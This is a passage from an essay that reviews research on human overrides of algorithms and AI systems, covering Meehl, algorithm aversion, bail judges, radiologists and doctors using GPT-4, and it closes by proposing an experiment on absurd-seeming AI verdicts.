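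A user's certainty therefore can't settle whether she may dismiss the answer. She can ask whether she would have doubted the premise before she saw where it led, as most people would doubt that only outcomes matter. She can also ask whether something would make her feel certain even if she were wrong. Custom and their own advantage had this effect on Wollstonecraft's opponents. Both also influence someone who eats meat and finds it absurd when an AI argues that this is wrong. The argument may still be bad, but her conviction counts for less against it than the conviction that surgeons shouldn't kill their patients counts against an argument that they may.

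## How accurate people are when they overrule a machine

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent decades comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas, gave the standard example of a justified override. An equation based on a professor's age, subject and introversion puts the chance that he will go to the movies tonight at 90%. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl thought no sensible person would stick with the equation.

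The 90% figure is based on people who resemble the professor in age, subject and introversion, and hardly any of them go to the movies with a newly broken leg. The doctor is right to overrule the equation because she is sure the leg is broken, she knows how that affects going out, and the equation can't take it into account. The diner who knows that two friends have already paid is in the same position when an AI has seen only the receipt.

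The prediction looks reasonable until you know about the broken leg, whereas a $450 share of a $215 bill looks wrong without any extra information. A user who finds an AI's answer absurd can ask herself what she knows, like the broken leg, that the AI doesn't, and sometimes she will find nothing.

### Too many broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies that compared experts with statistical rules. The rules nearly always did at least as well as the experts. When clinicians saw the rule's conclusion and could overrule it, they did so too often and spoiled more predictions than they corrected.

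One study compared clinicians with a rule for diagnosing progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. The rule was right in 83% of new cases. Without it, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. When they could see the rule's answer, they improved to 68% and 75%, but both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

Suppose that Meehl's equation is right about 90 professors out of 100. The doctor knows that two of the other ten have broken legs and corrects both predictions, which makes 92. She also changes ten more predictions because the men seemed tired or out of sorts, but the equation was right about nine of them. This fixes one mistake and adds nine, so the total falls to 84. Correcting for the broken legs helped, but she lost that gain by also acting on weaker evidence.

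Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians might do better than the rules if they overrode them less often, though hardly anyone had tested this. The studies they reviewed measured disagreement in general, without recording whether a clinician departed from a rule because its answer seemed absurd or because she slightly preferred her own.

### What an easy mistake does to trust

People may also overrule a machine because of its earlier mistakes. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. The pattern was the same in the second experiment,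 and it made little difference whether the aid missed targets or reported ones that weren't there.

In the older research, the closest case to an obviously wrong answer from an AI is an aid missing a target that anyone can see. But the experiments measured how people used the aid's later advice, which no longer looked ridiculous. They show that distrust spread from one kind of question to another.

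*Learning From the Slips of Others* suggests that errors on easy tasks stand out more. It also describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure someone sees strongly influences how she uses the system afterwards. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all predicted how much trust people lost after an error, but merely expecting automation to perform well did not.

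An error can lower people's opinion of an AI even if it isn't a silly one. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports three experiments in which people watched an AI pick out pedestrians near railway tracks and rated its performance. When the AI missed a person, its rating fell by about 30 points, even if that person was barely visible. If the person was easy for a human to see, the rating fell by only about another 12 points. However, the raters could see whether the AI was right, so the experiments don't show how people treat a verdict they can't check.

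The best-known work on this subject is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In the first of its five studies, about 360 people used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They then chose whether their pay would depend on their own further predictions or on a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had seen its predictions and the actual results, although it was more accurate than the participants. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

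That study was about choosing a forecaster for future questions. The model's mistakes were ordinary, such as placing a student too high or too low, and nobody had to judge an absurd-looking prediction. People who haven't watched an algorithm fail can be quite willing to follow it. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

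### Judging AI by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, separated silly mistakes from ordinary ones more carefully. They first rated the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by how many people got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success did not correlate with how hard people found the problems, so it was about as likely to fail on an easy one as on a hard one.

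They then paid 911 people to predict which problems ChatGPT would solve, and another 222 to predict the performance of a randomly chosen person. The first group's average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they misjudged which problems it would get wrong, expecting it to solve around 90% of the easiest and 65% of the hardest.

Some participants next saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on another problem, with a screenshot as evidence because some of its mistakes were hard to believe. A failure lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy for people. The measured slope implies that failing a problem nearly everyone solves lowered estimates about five percentage points more than failing one most people miss. When participants were judging another person, the difference was about eleven points. They were right to treat ChatGPT's mistakes on easy problems as less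 revealing than a person's, but in this set of problems those mistakes were no more revealing than its mistakes on hard ones.

In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI on 66% of both. At the end, participants decided whom to use for ten problems of each type. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones was the best plan, and would get about 14.4 of the 20 right on average. Using the AI for everything would get 13.2, and using people for everything would get 10.1. Someone who refused the AI because of its mistakes on easy problems would therefore do much worse than someone who used it for everything.

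When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of the 59 participants chose it for everything, and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a black box to 58 participants, only 15% chose it for everything, and 73% chose the best plan. The humanlike presentation seems to have encouraged people to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which can lead them to trust an AI too much or too little.

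The most relevant of their experiments used Dewey, a chatbot for parents that sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to install it in the front or the back is useless. A discussion of the best baby food is also useless, but much stranger.

*Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024) describes how the team planned to separate how strange a misunderstanding is from how useless the answer is. They took pairs of real conversations in which two parents had asked Dewey for the same thing in different words and it had misunderstood both. One group rated how reasonable each misunderstanding was from a human point of view, and another rated how useful the answers were. The team kept five pairs in which one misunderstanding was much less reasonable than the other but parents had found both answers about equally useless.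 Each participant in the main experiment would see two bad answers, along with some good ones that were the same for everyone.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 parents or expectant parents, and the less reasonable ones to 454. The less reasonable mistakes lowered estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more, and trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first of these groups (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

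Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people infer too much from unreasonable mistakes, because Dewey gave useful answers to a large majority of questions. But a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might also be worse at other questions than one that confuses two questions about car seats, and the experiment didn't compare chatbots that made different kinds of mistake. The experiment is still the best evidence that strangeness itself matters, since the useless answers differed in little else. However, the participants lost trust in the chatbot's next answer and had no reason to wonder whether the baby food answer was true, whereas a user who gets an absurd verdict has to decide whether to believe that verdict.

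Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that developers might train AI to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of simply maximizing answer quality. That would keep more people using a good system, but the remaining errors would be harder to notice, as with training on approval.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* formalizes how people use one of an AI's answers to judge its others, and also measured it. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change, so people don't usually dismiss a whole system for one failure. To find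 pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers had to train a program to predict them. As Dreyfuss and Raux describe the result, people would use an AI's math answers to judge its physics answers, but not its literature answers.

The harm in that study came mostly from overconfidence, as in its calculus example. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose for them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Neither study examined whether anyone dismissed an answer as absurd.

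### Judges, managers and hotline workers

Overrides at work ought to be a better test of Meehl's example than laboratory studies, because people at work often know something the machine doesn't, while laboratory participants have little chance to.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) examines American bail judges, who can overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who handled similar cases but released different shares of defendants.

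The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than if they had picked the cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but the successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events. A judge might learn in the courtroom that a defendant has lost his home since the algorithm's data was collected, which could justify an override. A shocking crime by somebody else she released last month would not, though it may weigh on her more.

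The researchers measured overrides of every kind, probably including some where the recommendation seemed absurd to the judge. A judge who found a recommendation absurd may have been among the 10% or the 90%. Every judge who overrides presumably thinks she has a good reason, so her conviction doesn't tell her which group she is in.

Managers seem to be no better than most judges at overruling a machine. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examines 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but still let managers hire whomever they liked. It reports that the managers who appeared to make the most exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner, even when the applicants had been similar.

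A more encouraging result comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scored calls for the risk to the child. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The researchers saw only the workers' decisions, so they couldn't tell whether a faulty score looked obviously wrong to the workers or just a bit high.

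### Radiologists and their own opinion

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz gave about 180 radiologists chest X-rays to read, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists. Yet its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make the radiologists more accurate, so they were good at using that information.

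The radiologists had trouble combining their own judgment with the AI's. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated the two opinions as independent. Both are based on the same X-ray, so a faint shadow that misleads one may well mislead the other. A doctor who counts their agreement as two separate opinions becomes too confident. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the doctor or the AI alone than to the doctor with the AI's help.

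The AI in this experiment gave probabilities, so a radiologist who thought a collapsed lung 20% likely might see a figure of 60%. That difference isn't ridiculous, so the results show how doctors weigh a surprising opinion rather than an impossible one.

Other researchers have found much the same outside medicine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better. When a user consults an AI that is more reliable than she is, her interventions therefore make the result worse on average.

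### Doctors with language models

The first widely reported trial of doctors using a chatbot for diagnosis tested GPT-4, which is now an earlier generation of AI. In late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The median score, which covered reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

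The trial, published in 2024, didn't measure whether doctors dismissed good answers. A doctor could score badly because she rejected GPT-4's diagnosis, never asked for one, typed in only part of the case, or left out the supporting reasons that the graders wanted.

Trials in 2025 had better results. In a second study by Goh's team, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients whose cases had no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Selin Everett and colleagues changed how 70 clinicians worked with the AI, which gave its own diagnosis and then set out where it and the clinician agreed and differed. Clinicians scored about 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional references. The AI alone scored about 90%, so the clinicians' changes to its answers still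 lowered the average a little.

Two trials in Pakistan show more clearly when a doctor helps. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues first trained doctors to use AI, including how to check its answers. In one trial, 58 of them worked on diagnostic cases, and those who had GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. The AI alone scored higher still, but doctors using it did better than the AI alone in 31% of the cases. Like the successful judges, they gained by noticing a specific fact, typically a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances that the AI had overlooked.

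In the other trial, 44 doctors who had been through the training received GPT-4o's advice on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and they had just spent about 20 hours learning how such systems go wrong.

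Results from actual clinics are rarer. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Some of the clinicians had an AI system that checked their notes and warned them of possible errors, and they could disregard the warnings. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the system. OpenAI built the underlying model, so there is reason for some caution about the results. The comparison also can't show how many of the disregarded warnings were right.

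All these trials used models weaker than those available in late 2026. A habit of overriding that did little harm with GPT-4 may do more harm with newer, more reliable models. The trials can't show whether doctors have since become more selective about when they override.

### Accepting answers that look wrong

People who distrust a machine after a silly mistake can also follow its bad advice. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 followed it, although they had walked in past a marked exit. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

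Hardly anyone would have endorsed the dark room on a questionnaire. But these people were in a hurry, they may have supposed that an emergency robot knew something they didn't, and an experiment in a university building feels safer than a real fire. Their behavior is therefore an imperfect measure of what they believed, but it does show that people can act on a bizarre instruction, especially when they have no time to think.

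Experts also go along with machines' errors when working at a desk. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing what they took to be an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose correctly about 20% of the time. The most experienced, who presumably found more of the wrong suggestions odd, chose correctly about 46% of the time.

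Laypeople may be worst at judging a machine's answers on the subjects they know least about. In a preregistered study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Chatbots working alone from the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. This was partly because users left out important details. But in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and users often didn't pick it out from the wrong suggestions alongside it.

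When a person chooses the wrong one of two suggestions, the mistake is at least as likely to come from accepting the wrong answer as from dismissing the right one. She may not have found either answer absurd, since two diagnoses can look equally sensible to someone without medical knowledge.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people similar freedom with puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in a 2026 paper, they secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. Participants chose to consult it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they did 25 points better than people without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Most people already think the ball costs 10 cents, so that wrong answer doesn't seem absurd to them when an AI gives it.

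### The missing experiment

None of these studies fully answers the question about the $450 share. Madhavan's participants and Dewey's parents distrusted later answers after a silly error. The judges and doctors decided about the answer in front of them, but nobody recorded whether it seemed absurd. In the studies of wrong advice, researchers used false advice and didn't test whether people would reject true advice that looked just as strange. No experiment described here shows how much less people believe a reliable AI's verdict because it seems absurd, or whether they are right to believe it less.

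To test this, an experiment would need four kinds of verdict, all on questions with checkable answers. Each verdict would contradict the answer the participant had already given, so that absurd verdicts could be compared with ordinary disagreements.

| | Seems absurd to the participant | Seems merely different |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | The rope around the Earth rises 1.9 meters, to someone who said a hair's breadth | Each share is $43, to someone who made it $45 |
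| AI is wrong | Each share of a $215 bill is $450, to someone who made it $43 | Each share is $45, to someone who made it $43 |

Participants would learn the AI's true record before they started. Researchers would need many real answers, with right and wrong ones in their usual proportions. If they used equal numbers of each, the AI would be wrong half the time, so it wouldn't be a more reliable judge, and telling people that it was right 95% of the time would be a lie. If 400 people each saw 100 answers from an AI that was right 95% of the time, there would be 2,000 wrong answers and 38,000 right ones. If 30% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones seemed absurd, there would be 600 absurd-seeming errors and 760 absurd-seeming truths, which is enough to study both.

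After each verdict, participants would estimate how likely it was to be right, and their pay would depend on the accuracy of these estimates, as it did when Dreyfuss and Raux asked for predictions about ChatGPT. Also asking whether the verdict seems absurd might lead people to think it is. So half the participants could rate how strange the verdicts seem, without being told where they came from, and the other half could estimate how likely the verdicts are to be right. Because what seems absurd varies from person to person, the two groups would have to be similar in education and in the answers they had given.

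In the example, an absurd-seeming verdict is right about 56% of the time (760 out of 1,360). Participants who put the chance at 10% are dismissing far too much, and those who put it at 95% are giving too little weight to the absurdity. Their estimates for verdicts that differed from their own without seeming absurd would show how much of the drop in their estimates was due to absurdity and how much to being contradicted. To test whether people are harder on machines, another group could see the same verdicts attributed to a human expert with the same record. The researchers would have to report results separately for bills, probability puzzles and medical questions, because an average could make people look accurate when they were too trusting about one subject and too dismissive about another.
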